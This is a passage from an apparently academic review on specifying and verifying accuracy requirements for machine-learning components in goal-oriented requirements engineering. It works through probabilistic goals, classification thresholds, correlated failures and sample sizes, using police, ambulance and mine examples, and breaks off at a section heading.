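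Labels also limit how far engineers can refine a goal, because splitting a goal also splits its training examples. The behavioural annotations averaged about 140 per code, and some of the narrowest codes had too few positive examples to train a reliable model. Broad codes had plenty of examples, but they mixed such different passages that models learned them poorly and investigators found them hard to trust.

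The team improved performance by merging narrow codes into broader ones, but this also changes what the scores measure. If a merged code covers 900 examples of a common behaviour and 100 of a rare one, a model that finds 95 per cent of the common examples and none of the rare ones still has a respectable recall of 0.855.

The team also relabelled the text in smaller units, which helped because models learned badly from long segments with a single behavioural code. A possible drawback is that shorter segments contain less context, and one investigator in Nowack and colleagues' study defined accuracy as understanding context the way a human does.

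### The three-part specification

For a learned agent, an operation is one run of a model on one input. Alrajeh and colleagues specify it in three parts:

1. An input condition describes the structure of the data that the model receives, in this case a segment of text.
2. An inference specification defines the model *M* as a mapping from an input *x* to the probability that some feature is present: *M(x) ↦ P(feature | x) ∈ [0, 1]*.
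3. A performance guarantee sets thresholds on measured quantities, for example a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.85.

The input condition resembles a domain precondition, because it describes when the operation makes sense rather than restricting it to serve a goal. The inference specification is very weak if it only states the type of output, since any function from text to numbers between 0 and 1 satisfies it, including one that always returns 0.5. Read literally, it requires the number to be the true probability, so the scores must be calibrated, which the performance guarantee doesn't test.

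The performance guarantee therefore contains almost everything that separates a good model from a bad one. Alrajeh and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic analogue of the classical postcondition. The analogy is loose because, in Letier and van Lamsweerde's scheme, a single bad run violates a required postcondition, but it can't violate a precision of 0.75, which is a property of many runs taken together.

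The three parts contain no counterpart to the trigger condition, which obliges an agent to act, although the prototype has such an obligation. According to Nowack and colleagues, it classifies new data as they arrive, without waiting for a user to ask. An engineer could write this as an ordinary trigger, "a new segment has arrived". The software could satisfy this trigger exactly, because it concerns when the model runs, not whether the answer is right. The team also requires an investigator to approve a prediction before anyone acts on it. This requirement appears in the goal model as an assumption about the investigator, but it has the form of a required precondition on acting.

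### The missing cut-off

The inference specification and the performance guarantee do not quite fit together. The model returns a probability, but precision and recall count flags, and a segment is either flagged or not. To get from one to the other, the engineers need a decision rule with a cut-off *t*:

*flag x if and only if M(x) ≥ t*

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation of a popular machine-learning library, compares the two outputs to the chance of rain tomorrow and the decision whether to take an umbrella. The library's default cut-off is 0.5.

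An invented example shows how much depends on the cut-off. A model scores ten segments. The four that contain the feature get 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45. Of the other six, one gets 0.70, one gets 0.30, and the rest get less than 0.10.

| Cut-off | Segments flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
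| 0.20 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.50, the model fails the example guarantee because its recall is too low. With the same scores, it passes at 0.40 and fails again at 0.20, where its precision is too low. Alrajeh and colleagues report no cut-off. Unless the specification includes one, an engineer who adjusts it later, perhaps to reduce the number of alerts, can break the guarantee without changing the model or violating any written rule.

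### Six models against the example thresholds

The prototype contains 25 models for its 15 learned goals. Fifteen are versions of BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of general text, that the team trained further on its own labelled examples. The other ten use inductive logic programming (ILP), in which a program searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021), which Alrajeh and colleagues cite for this technique, describes a learner that proposes a set of rules and looks for an example that the rules fail to cover. It then derives a constraint that explains the failure, uses the constraint to discard every set of rules with the same fault, and tries again. The result is a formula, which the engineers of the mine's camera lacked. But because the learner fits the formula to examples, the formula can still be wrong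 about new ones.

Alrajeh and colleagues publish results for three BERT models and three ILP learners. In the table below, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column shows whether each model meets thresholds of 0.75 for precision and 0.85 for recall. Alrajeh and colleagues give these thresholds only as an example and do not say they applied them to these models.

| Task | Labelled examples | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Meets both thresholds? |
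|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 957 | BERT | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 1 | 957 | ILP | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | No, recall too low |
| 2 | 664 | BERT | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | No, recall too low |
| 2 | 664 | ILP | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | No, both too low |
| 3 | 72 | BERT | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.77 | No, precision too low |
| 3 | 72 | ILP | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | Yes |

Only two of the six models meet both thresholds, one for task 1 and one for task 3. Task 2 has no model that would be acceptable by this standard.

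The two models for task 2 might make up for each other's misses. Nowack and colleagues write that the team trained several models for the same feature to avoid overlooking a positive case, which suggests that a flag from any one of them counts. If both models ran on the same test segments and their misses are independent, together they would miss 0.22 × 0.30 ≈ 0.07 of the true cases, for a recall of about 0.93. But their false alarms would also add up. Precision would be between about 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how much the false alarms overlap, which is still below 0.75. The team's goal model shows such models as separate alternatives in an OR-refinement, but a system that combines their flags is another design, and its precision and recall would need to be measured separately.

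On task 3, which had the fewest examples, ILP did better than BERT. Both models found every true case, so the whole gain is in precision. Alrajeh and colleagues take this as support for using ILP where data are sparse. They may be right, but this is a single task, and they do not report the size of any test set. A precision of 0.83 could come from only six flags, five of them correct. The specification does not set how many examples a team needs before such a figure is meaningful.

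The team ranked recall above precision because it considered a missed suspect worse than a false alarm. The tool's design is another reason to favor recall. Investigators check the passages it flags, so they can catch false alarms, but in normal use they may never look at a passage it did not flag. False alarms still matter to investigators, one of whom told the interviewers that an earlier tool had identified things correctly but with many false positives.

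In the KAOS model, the team recorded this preference as a soft goal. Engineers can use a soft goal to compare alternatives, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough. The BERT model for task 3 has perfect recall, but 38 per cent of its flags are false and it fails the example guarantee.

Meeting a threshold for each feature also does not ensure that the goals above them meet it. For the offence category that requires two codes, if a separate model detects each code with a recall of 0.85 and their misses are independent, both flags appear in only 0.85² ≈ 0.72 of the true cases. Alrajeh and colleagues do not calculate what precision or recall their higher-level goals would reach.

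### Provisional assignments and data realisability

Letier and van Lamsweerde listed the reasons why an agent cannot realise a goal, such as an unreadable variable or a missing deadline, and proved that the list is complete. An engineer can therefore check a goal against the list before anyone builds the agent. If none of the reasons applies, some agent can realise the goal.

The police team had no such test. It assigned goals to learned agents provisionally, trained the models and then looked at the results. If a model did badly, the team relabelled or restructured the data, revised the goal, or gave the goal to another model, to ordinary software or to a person. Operationalisation followed assignment, as in the classical order, but its outcome also determined whether the assignment could stand. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) builds a general method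 around such revisions.

Alrajeh and colleagues propose extending KAOS with data realisability, which is how feasible it is to assign a goal to a learned agent given the available data, the quality of the labels and whether a model can learn the target. They leave the formal definition to future work. A simple definition might be that a goal is data-realisable by a learning method, for a given dataset and thresholds, if a model that the method trains on one part of the data meets the thresholds on the rest.

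In this version, whether a goal is realisable depends on the agent, the thresholds and the data. With the 72 examples of task 3 and the example thresholds, the goal was realisable by ILP but not by BERT. A stricter threshold or another batch of data could reverse the answer. The classical definition also makes realisability relative to an agent, but it does not include thresholds or data.

Engineers can check part of data realisability before training a model, by counting positive examples and measuring how well annotators agree. A code with only a handful of examples or constant disagreement is a poor candidate. Engineers usually find out whether a model can learn the target by training one. Data realisability is therefore a prediction until that test, and the early checks can save a team some wasted work but cannot replace training.

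A classifier that has met its thresholds can also fall below them later because people have started to write differently, whereas the proof for the pump controller stays valid until someone changes the goal or the operations. Investigators told the interviewers that offenders' behaviour, the data and government guidance keep changing, and they wanted regular updates to the features that the tool looks for. Even the first measurements may not reflect how the tool performs in use, because the agency and the researchers removed personal and other sensitive material from the text before labelling it. If the finished tool reads unredacted text, its inputs will differ from those on which the team measured precision and recall.

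## Can a goal be specified as holding in a stated share of cases, or to a degree?

The police team published example thresholds for single classifiers, but did not calculate how these would affect higher-level goals. KAOS already had a method for such calculations, developed for ambulances, pumps and trains, which also fail occasionally. Engineers write "in at least 95 per cent of cases" into a goal, estimate how often each part of a design fails, and calculate whether the whole design will meet that target.

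### Giving a percentage a meaning

Engineers often compare designs by scoring each one on several goals, such as 0.7 for "fast allocation" and 0.1 for "fast call-taking", and choosing the design with the best weighted average. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (2004), object that such numbers have no physical interpretation. Nobody can say what it means to satisfy "fast intervention" to degree 0.7. Nobody can check the weights either, such as 3 for one subgoal and 5 for another, even once the system is running.

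Two kinds of measurable quantity can be attached to a goal. A quality variable is a random variable defined over a stated set of cases, called its sample space. For the London ambulance service, the quality variable is the time from the first report of an incident to the arrival of the first ambulance, and the sample space is all reported incidents. An objective function is a quantity, calculated from such variables, that the designers want to maximize or minimize.

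| Objective function | Target | Current value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents reached within 8 minutes | 50% | 35% |
| Share of incidents reached within 14 minutes | 95% | 80% |

The government set both targets in 1992, and anyone with the service's records can check whether it meets them.

The choice of sample space matters as much as the percentage. Letier and van Lamsweerde allow a mine's water alarm to miss one in 10,000 of the moments when the water becomes critical. They allow false alarms in one eight-hour working shift in 1,000, counting by shift because a higher-level goal limits how many shifts the mine may lose.

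Suppose the camera and network described earlier took over this alarm. The engineers would have an error rate per image, and at ten images a second a shift contains 288,000 images. Even with only one false alarm per million images, and independent errors, the probability of at least one in a shift would be

*1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25*

which is 250 times the target. If the errors cluster, they spoil fewer shifts, but the engineers have to count shifts to find out how many.

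### Combining delays

Letier and van Lamsweerde write refinement equations, which relate a goal's quality variables to those of its subgoals. For example, the response time is the time to mobilise an ambulance, plus its expected driving time, plus any delay on the way. An incident is dropped if no ambulance is mobilised, or if the ambulance goes to the wrong place or fails to arrive.

The share of response times under 14 minutes depends on how the three durations vary, so the engineers estimate a probability distribution for each. If two delays are independent, the density of their sum is

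*f(x) = ∫₀ˣ f₁(i) · f₂(x − i) di*

The integral covers every way of dividing a total delay *x* between the two.

Some equations have a place for exactly the kind of error a classifier makes. An available ambulance may look busy to the dispatchers, who then send one from further away. For a square town of side *L* with *n* available ambulances, of which a share *f* wrongly appear busy, the probability that the nearest known ambulance is within distance *x* is

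*1 − (1 − x²/L²)ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᶠ⁾*

For example, if *x²/L²* = 0.02 and *n* = 100, the probability is 0.87 with no such errors and 0.84 with *f* = 0.1. If a learned component judged availability, its error rate would replace *f*.

Letier and van Lamsweerde used their model to compare three designs for London, with plausible but fictitious inputs. The paper-based system reached 84 per cent of incidents within 14 minutes. Automating call-taking and allocation raised this to 93 per cent, and automating mobilisation as well raised it to 95 per cent. When they increased the probabilities of three kinds of error, including wrong beliefs about availability, the last design's figure fell to 90 per cent. They recommend using such figures to compare designs, not to predict performance. Engineers can also use the equations to derive, from a target, the highest error rate a component may have.

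### One probability per goal

Estimating whole distributions takes a lot of work. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, reduce each goal to two numbers. Its required degree of satisfaction (RDS) is the lowest acceptable probability that it holds, which usually comes from a standard or regulation. Its estimated probability of satisfaction, *P(G)*, is what engineers calculate from the obstacles. The difference is the severity of violation:

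*SV(G) = RDS(G) − P(G)*

A probabilistic goal has the form

*C ⇒ Pr≥RDS [ΘT]*

where *C* is the current condition, *T* the target and Θ a temporal operator such as "in the next state" or "within 14 minutes". An ordinary KAOS goal is the special case with an RDS of 1. For the ambulances, *C* is "an incident has been reported", *T* is "an ambulance is on the scene" and the RDS is 0.95. *P(G)* is the share of behaviours with the target among those in which *C* occurs, so quiet nights without incidents do not improve it.

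Their calculation, again with illustrative numbers, starts from the obstacles that can keep a mobilised ambulance from arriving within 11 minutes. It may get lost. In 20 per cent of cases the crew is in an unfamiliar area, in 10 per cent the satellite navigation is not working, and when both are true the ambulance gets lost 95 per cent of the time:

*0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019*

It may also get stuck in traffic (2 per cent) or break down (0.5 per cent). Of the ambulances that get lost, get stuck or break down, 99, 98 and 100 per cent respectively arrive late. The probability of arriving late for any of these reasons is

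*1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99)(1 − 0.02 × 0.98)(1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.043*

The engineers then work upwards through the goals. Of the allocated ambulances, 60 per cent are at a station, where a fax or a phone call can mobilise them, and 40 per cent are on the road.

| Goal | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A mobilised ambulance arrives within 11 minutes | 1 − 0.043 | 0.957 |
| Fax or phone mobilises an ambulance at its station | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.995 |
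| An allocated ambulance is mobilised | 0.60 × 0.995 + 0.40 × 0.98 | 0.989 |
| An allocated ambulance arrives in time | 0.989 × 0.957 | 0.947 |
| An ambulance is on the scene within 14 minutes | 0.98 × 0.947 | 0.928 |

The factor 0.98 in the last row is the probability that the dispatchers allocate an ambulance within a minute. (In the third row, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde print 0.984, but this must be a slip, because their next result follows only from 0.989.)

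The design falls 2.2 percentage points short of the 95 per cent standard. Any one of the three obstacles alone would leave the service above 95 per cent, but all three together bring it below. If nothing else changes, the share of mobilised ambulances that arrive in time has to rise to 0.95 / (0.98 × 0.989) ≈ 0.980, so the engineers must more than halve the share that arrive late.

The figure of 0.928 is too low in one respect. The method divides the 14 minutes into fixed allowances of one minute for allocation, two for mobilisation and 11 for driving. If allocation takes 90 seconds and the drive eight minutes, the ambulance arrives in time, but the calculation counts a failure because allocation exceeded its one-minute allowance. The 2004 equations avoid this error by adding the actual delays.

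### A share of all cases, or a minimum in each?

"In 95 per cent of cases" can mean two things. Suppose 80 per cent of calls come from the city centre, where 99 per cent of ambulances arrive in time, and 20 per cent from a suburb, where 80 per cent do. Over all calls, the share is

*0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.952*

and the service meets its target. But the double arrow in the formula means "in every state", so read literally, the probability must reach 0.95 wherever someone reports an incident. By that reading the service fails, because the suburb gets only 0.80.

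Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, a doctoral thesis that van Lamsweerde supervised, adopts the strict reading and defines a goal's satisfaction rate as the lowest probability of success from any possible state. If an alarm sounds in time with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the state the system starts from, its satisfaction rate is 0.1. Cailliau uses the lowest probability to be cautious, and notes that estimating how long a system will spend in each state can be very hard at the requirements stage.

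The choice matters a lot for a learned agent, because a test normally gives an average. The mine's network is right on about 98 per cent of images when few are fogged, but its satisfaction rate in the strict sense is at most 80 per cent, because that is its accuracy on fogged images. To get the strict figure, engineers have to report results separately for each condition, so they must already know which conditions to separate.

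The strict reading also causes trouble for goals that say "always". In Cailliau's account, the goal "the water level stays above the minimum" has a rate of zero if even one possible state has too little water. Cailliau therefore recommends adding a time limit, such as "stays above the minimum for the next 30 minutes".

### When failures coincide

Most steps in the ambulance calculation multiply probabilities as if failures were independent. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde justify this with a proposition that the subgoals in a complete, consistent and minimal refinement are independent. Their proof shows only that no subgoal entails or rules out another. Such goals can still tend to fail together. In a snowstorm, for example, crews respond late and the roads are slow, although neither problem implies the other. Cailliau later calls independence a difficult condition to guarantee.

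How much this matters depends on how the parts fit together. For steps in a sequence, engineers can avoid the assumption by measuring each step only on the cases that got through the step before:

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)*

If snow delays both steps, the second factor already reflects it.

Assuming that failures are unrelated is riskier with backups. The ambulance stations can receive an order by fax, which works in 90 per cent of cases, or by phone, which works in 95 per cent. If the failures are unrelated, both channels fail in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent of cases, which gives the 0.995 in the table. But if the fax also fails every time the phone does, perhaps because they share a line, the stations receive only 95 per cent of orders, the same as with the phone alone, and the figure for the top goal drops from 0.928 to 0.902.

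The obstacles include another backup, because a crew that knows the area can do without satellite navigation. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 gives 2 per cent as the share of cases in which a crew has neither. If the navigation fails only in unfamiliar areas, that share is 10 per cent. This change alone lowers the top goal to about 0.857 and raises the severity of violation from 0.022 to 0.093, though no single failure has become more frequent.

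Dependence can also change which obstacle ranks as most serious. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde applied their method to a planned carpooling service with 63 basic obstacles. When they assessed the obstacles one at a time, "driver gets lost" ranked worst, ahead of "stuck in traffic jam", although they had estimated its probability at 6 per cent and the traffic jam's at 10. A driver can get lost on the way to the pick-up and again on the way to the destination, so the method counts the obstacle twice. This gives a success rate of 0.94² ≈ 0.884, which is 6.6 points below the required 95 per cent. But if the same drivers get lost on both legs, 94 per cent of rides still succeed, and the shortfall is only one point, against five for the traffic jam.

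Cailliau's thesis gives a way to account for shared causes that an engineer can name. For example, a cooling system needs an open valve and a running pump, and both need electricity, which is unavailable 4 per cent of the time. The system's true success rate is 0.96, but multiplying the two success rates gives 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92 because it counts the power cut twice. The improved procedure lists the smallest sets of obstacles that would defeat each goal. It then merges the subgoals' lists, so that "no power" appears only once, and calculates the probability that at least one set occurs.

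Identifying the shared cause can also expose a bad design. While looking for variables that were not independent, Letier and van Lamsweerde noticed that their mine used one water sensor both to start the pump and to trigger the alarm that warns miners when the pump has failed. If that sensor fails, the pump does not start and the miners get no warning.

### Learned agents that fail together

Two neural networks that look at the same images share causes of failure too. Suppose the mine runs two of them and raises the flag if either detects high water. Let each miss 1 per cent of cases on clean images and 20 per cent on fogged ones, with 5 per cent of images fogged, and let their misses be unrelated among the clean images and among the fogged ones. Each network misses 1.95 per cent of cases overall, so an engineer who assumes independence expects both to miss in

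*0.0195² ≈ 0.0004*

The actual figure is

*0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.20² ≈ 0.0021*

or more than five times as many. Fog makes an image hard for both networks, and most of the double misses occur there.

An engineer who knows about the fog can enter it in the model as a shared obstacle. Other shared causes are harder to identify. Networks trained on the same photographs have the same gaps, so if nobody photographed the water by torchlight, they may all fail by torchlight. If an annotator consistently mislabelled foam, every network may learn the mistake. Networks may also start from the same pretrained model, like the 15 versions of BERT in the police prototype, and inherit its weaknesses.

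Using two different learning methods may make the models' misses less dependent on each other, but doesn't make them independent. The combined recall of about 0.93 for task 2 in the police project assumed independent misses. Without that assumption, the two models' results only show that the combined recall is between 0.78, which BERT reaches alone, and 1. It would be 0.78 if the rule learner missed everything that BERT misses, which is conceivable because both learned from the same labelled examples. To reach a combined recall of 0.85, the rule learner has to find about a third of the cases that BERT misses. The team can check this by running both models on the same labelled test set and counting the true cases that neither finds. They can then use this count instead of the product in the calculation.

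### When the estimates are uncertain

In the carpooling model, the service would fulfil an estimated 28 per cent of ride requests, below the required 95 per cent. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde based the model's 63 failure rates on their own and their colleagues' experience of carpooling, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on those guesses.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's later paper, *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering* (2015), replaces each failure rate with a probability distribution over possible rates. An expert might estimate that a smoke detector is broken in 2.7 per cent of fires, with a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is below 2.4 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is above 3 per cent. A program repeatedly draws one rate for each obstacle and calculates the probability that the top goal holds, producing a distribution of that probability.

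Engineers can then calculate two figures. The violation uncertainty is the probability that the goal's true rate is below the RDS. The uncertainty spread describes how far below the RDS the results lie. For the *k* results *xᵢ* that fall short, it is

*√( Σ (xᵢ − RDS)² / k )*

In the paper's example, people must evacuate a building in time in 98 per cent of fires. The results range from about 80 to 90 per cent, all below the target, so the violation uncertainty is 1. Better estimates of the same obstacles would probably not change the conclusion that the goal is violated. When the violation uncertainty is closer to one half, more data could settle whether the goal is met.

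Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also test the experts by having them estimate rates that are already known. In the same example, the known failure rate of a temperature sensor was 4.4 per cent. One expert estimated 2.3 to 2.8 per cent, which was too low, and the other estimated 4.1 to 5.2 per cent. One method of combining their estimates still gave the first expert 45 per cent of the weight. A few known rates are weak evidence for setting such weights.

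For a learned agent, test results can replace the expert's guess, and a small test set produces a wider distribution. But the program draws each rate separately, so it doesn't account for errors that affect all the rates together. If the test images were cleaner than those in the mine, every estimated error rate will be too low, and the distribution for the top goal will be too narrow and centered on the wrong value.

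### Goals that hold to a degree

A probability describes how often a goal holds, but not by how much it fails. *Fuzzy Goals for Requirements-driven Adaptation*, by Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini, extends KAOS to cover the size of a failure. Its method, FLAGS, distinguishes crisp goals, which either hold or don't, from fuzzy goals, which hold to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a laundry should always have fewer than five dirty garments waiting. If this goal is crisp, it fails equally with six garments or sixty. Making it fuzzy means giving it a membership function, a curve that assigns degree 1 to small piles and lower degrees as the pile grows past the limit.

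Suppose the curve gives six garments a degree of 0.7. A laundry with six garments waiting every evening satisfies the goal to degree 0.7 every day but never meets the crisp version. Another laundry has three garments waiting on nine evenings out of ten and forty on the tenth. It meets the crisp goal 90 per cent of the time but misses it by a wide margin on the other evenings. Shares and degrees also combine differently. The share of days on which A and B both hold depends on how often they fail on the same day, whereas in fuzzy logic the degree of "A and B" is usually the smaller of the two degrees, or their product.

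The number of garments is measurable, but an engineer chooses the curve, so the complaint about scores without physical meaning applies to the curve. A fuzzy goal suits a learned agent that estimates a quantity. If a network reports the water level in centimetres, an error of two centimetres is better than one of fifty, and a curve can express how much better. A fuzzy goal suits a yes-or-no flag less well, because a single flag is either right or wrong, and the score behind it does not measure how nearly correct it is. However, FLAGS has an operator for "always, except in at most some *x* cases", which could take a count of wrong flags as its input.

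### Goals whose solution is a policy

Engineers use the methods described so far to judge a fixed design. In *Modeling and Reasoning about Uncertainty in Goal Models*, Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos instead look for a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible outcome. They extend iStar, another goal-modelling language, by giving each task a set of possible effects with probabilities. For each quality they care about, such as cost or privacy, people assign utilities between 0 and 1 to the outcomes and a weight to the quality itself. A program searches for the policy with the highest expected utility.

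Their example is a researcher who books a trip and then applies for reimbursement. Booking works 95 per cent of the time. A paper form arrives with probability 0.90 and an online form with probability 0.99. A committee approves 90 per cent of paper applications but only half of the online ones, while the head of department approves 70 per cent of either. The two best combinations for success are

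*paper form and committee: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77*

*online form and head of department: 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 0.66*

With the researcher's weights for cost, efficiency, privacy and avoiding losses, the program still recommends the online form and the head of department. This plan has an expected utility of 0.55, against 0.46 for the paper form and the committee with the same refundable ticket. The success probabilities could come from past applications, but the utilities and weights are the kind of numbers that Letier and van Lamsweerde objected to. Liaskos and colleagues suggest obtaining the weights by having people compare qualities in pairs, which makes the answers more consistent but still leaves nothing to check them against.

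The probabilities in this model can depend on earlier events, as the committee's decision depends on the form. A classifier's test results fit this format well. The flag goes on with a probability equal to the network's recall when the water is high, and to its false-alarm rate when it isn't. The policy can then prescribe one action for "flag on" and another for "flag off". It cannot prescribe an action for "flag wrong" because nobody knows at the time that the flag is wrong, whereas the researcher does find out whether the committee has refused.

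### Which numbers can a test supply?

| Number | What it means | Who or what usually supplies it | Can a test of a learned agent supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required degree of satisfaction | Lowest acceptable probability of success | Regulators, customers | No |
| Probability of a leaf goal or obstacle | Share of cases in which it occurs | Records, experts | Yes, if the test counts the same cases |
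| Satisfaction rate in the strict sense | Probability of success in the worst state | Calculation from worst-case estimates | Only for conditions tested separately |
| Distribution over a probability | How plausible each possible rate is | Several experts | Yes, but without errors common to the whole test |
| Fuzzy degree | How nearly one case meets the goal | An engineer's curve, applied to a measurement | The measurement, but not the curve |
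| Probability of a task's effect | Chance of an outcome under given conditions | Records, analysts | Yes, separately for each condition |
| Utility and weight | How much people value an outcome | The people concerned | No |

The best fit for a classifier's error rate is the probabilistic goal, though overall accuracy is the wrong rate to use. The probability of *C ⇒ T* covers only the cases in which *C* is true. For the goal "if the text has the feature, the model flags it", this is the share of true cases that the model flags, which is its recall. Precision belongs to the reverse goal, "if the model flags the text, the text has the feature". The example thresholds of Alrajeh and colleagues therefore translate into two probabilistic goals:

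*FeaturePresent ⇒ Pr≥0.85 [○ Flagged]*

*Flagged ⇒ Pr≥0.75 [FeaturePresent]*

A goal such as "investigators see the relevant passages" starts from what is in the text, so its calculation uses recall. Goals about the investigators' workload start from a flag, so they use precision, which engineers must recalculate whenever the feature becomes rarer or more common.

Writing the thresholds this way also shows that the police team's version left unclear whether the first goal must hold across all true cases or for each kind of behaviour. The merged code's recall of 0.855 meets the goal across all true cases. But the model found none of the rare examples, so its recall for that kind of behaviour is zero, and the goal fails if it must hold for each kind.

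## How are accuracy thresholds chosen, and what data can show that they are met?

To test a threshold such as "recall of at least 0.95", engineers also need to know which inputs it covers and how confident they must be that it is met. A complete performance guarantee therefore specifies a metric, a threshold, a population of inputs and a level of confidence. An example is "with 95 per cent confidence, the model flags at least 95 per cent of the passages that contain the feature, among all messages seized this year".

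Templates for practitioners often give measures and minimum values but no population or confidence level. For example, *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, 2022) suggests minimum percentages for accuracy, precision and recall in its entry for a model's goals, but specifies neither. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) cites a fuller view from Berry, another requirements researcher, that the specification consists of the measures, their acceptable values, and the information about context that justifies those values. The context information covers the population, at least loosely, but Berry's view still leaves out the confidence level.

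### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The wrong metric can make a useless model look good. A data scientist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed gave the example of a dataset in which 10 per cent of the records contain errors. A classifier that always predicts "no error" is 90 per cent accurate on this dataset but finds none of the errors.

The population matters because precision falls when positive cases become rarer, as with the mine's alarms. Take a classifier with a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.92, like the best of the police team's models, and assume that half of the test inputs were positive. Its false-alarm rate *f*, the share of negative inputs that it flags, then follows from

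*0.94 / (0.94 + f) = 0.92, so f ≈ 0.082*

If only 1 per cent of real inputs are positive, the same model's precision is about 0.10. Even a precision of 0.75 would require cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.3 per cent. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by setting limits on recall and the false-alarm rate, which do not depend on how common positive cases are, and calculating precision separately for each population. Both rates still change if the cases become harder to recognise.

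Confidence in a model's recall depends on how many positive cases it is tested on. A model with true recall *r* finds all of *n* independent positive cases with probability *rⁿ*. If a model finds all *n*, engineers can claim a recall of at least *r* with 95 per cent confidence when *rⁿ* is 0.05 or less.

| Recall to be shown | Positive cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
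| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the number of positive cases needed to support a recall of 0.95 from 59 to 93. Twelve positive cases with no misses support a recall of only about 0.78. Negative inputs don't count towards recall, so a team that samples at random from a population with 1 per cent positive cases has to label about 300,000 inputs to obtain 2,995 positive ones.

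### Deriving a threshold from the system's goal

The ambulance calculations showed how engineers can work back from a target for the whole service to a component's maximum allowable error rate. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar process for safety. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a documented argument that a learned component is safe enough for a particular system.

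The method starts from the hazards that engineers have identified for the whole system and the risk they consider acceptable, which they can base on the performance of an existing system, on standards, or on the judgement of experts and users. They then decide how much of the job the learned component must do. A second sensor or a person who checks the output may reduce its share. For example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. At this stage, the requirement would apply equally to a hand-programmed component.

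Engineers next translate the requirement into quantities they can measure on a model's output. For instance, the component must locate a feature to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do both whatever the person's pose and in all the light conditions it will meet. The guidance gives the 0.93 only to illustrate the form of such a requirement and does not derive it.

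Suppose a hypothetical braking system may fail in at most one encounter in 1,000, and can stop in time if its detector finds the pedestrian in any of the first three images. If misses are independent across images, the detector may miss up to 10 per cent of images, because 0.1³ = 0.001. If it always misses a pedestrian in either all three images or none, it may miss only 0.1 per cent. The thresholds derived from this goal therefore differ by a factor of 100, and engineers need data on consecutive images to know which one applies.

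### Matching human performance

People's performance is an obvious standard for a machine that takes over their task. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into requirements that a program can check. If a change to an image, such as frost or blur, does not affect people's ability to recognise an object, it should not affect the model's ability either.

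Hu and colleagues used a measure called Δv for how much an image has changed to the human eye. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus an established score of how much visual information survives, so values near 1 mean that little of that information is left. About 2,000 people recruited online looked at original and altered images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. Hu and colleagues grouped the answers by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For artificial frost, people were not significantly less accurate up to a Δv of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those they gave for barely altered images up to 0.91.

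These limits give two requirements for frost:

- Within Δv ≤ 0.84, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- Within Δv ≤ 0.91, the model must keep its original answers at least as often as it does under minimal changes.

Checking the second requirement, consistency, doesn't require labels, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other. It can also reveal faults that measuring accuracy misses. For example, one model ranked second for accuracy on compressed images but last for consistency.

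None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. This sounds worse than it is. With added visual noise, the widely used model ResNet50 lost 0.0045 in accuracy, with a standard error of 0.0061. To pass, it needed

*0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≤ 0*

and the left side is about 0.015. The loss was smaller than its own standard error, so the test did not establish that the model was worse on noisy images. It only failed to establish that the model was as good.

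The human data also contribute less to the guarantee than the paper's title suggests. They determine how much frost or blur the model must cope with, but the accuracy threshold is the model's own accuracy on clean images. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that passes because it recognises one car in three both before and after a change in brightness. A safety requirement would also need an absolute minimum accuracy.

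The limits also depend on the experiment. A driver usually has longer than 200 milliseconds to look, so the true human limit may be higher. On a dataset of smaller, blurrier pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The limit is the point where the decline becomes statistically significant, so a study with fewer participants might have missed small declines and set the limit too high.

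### Weighing the costs of errors

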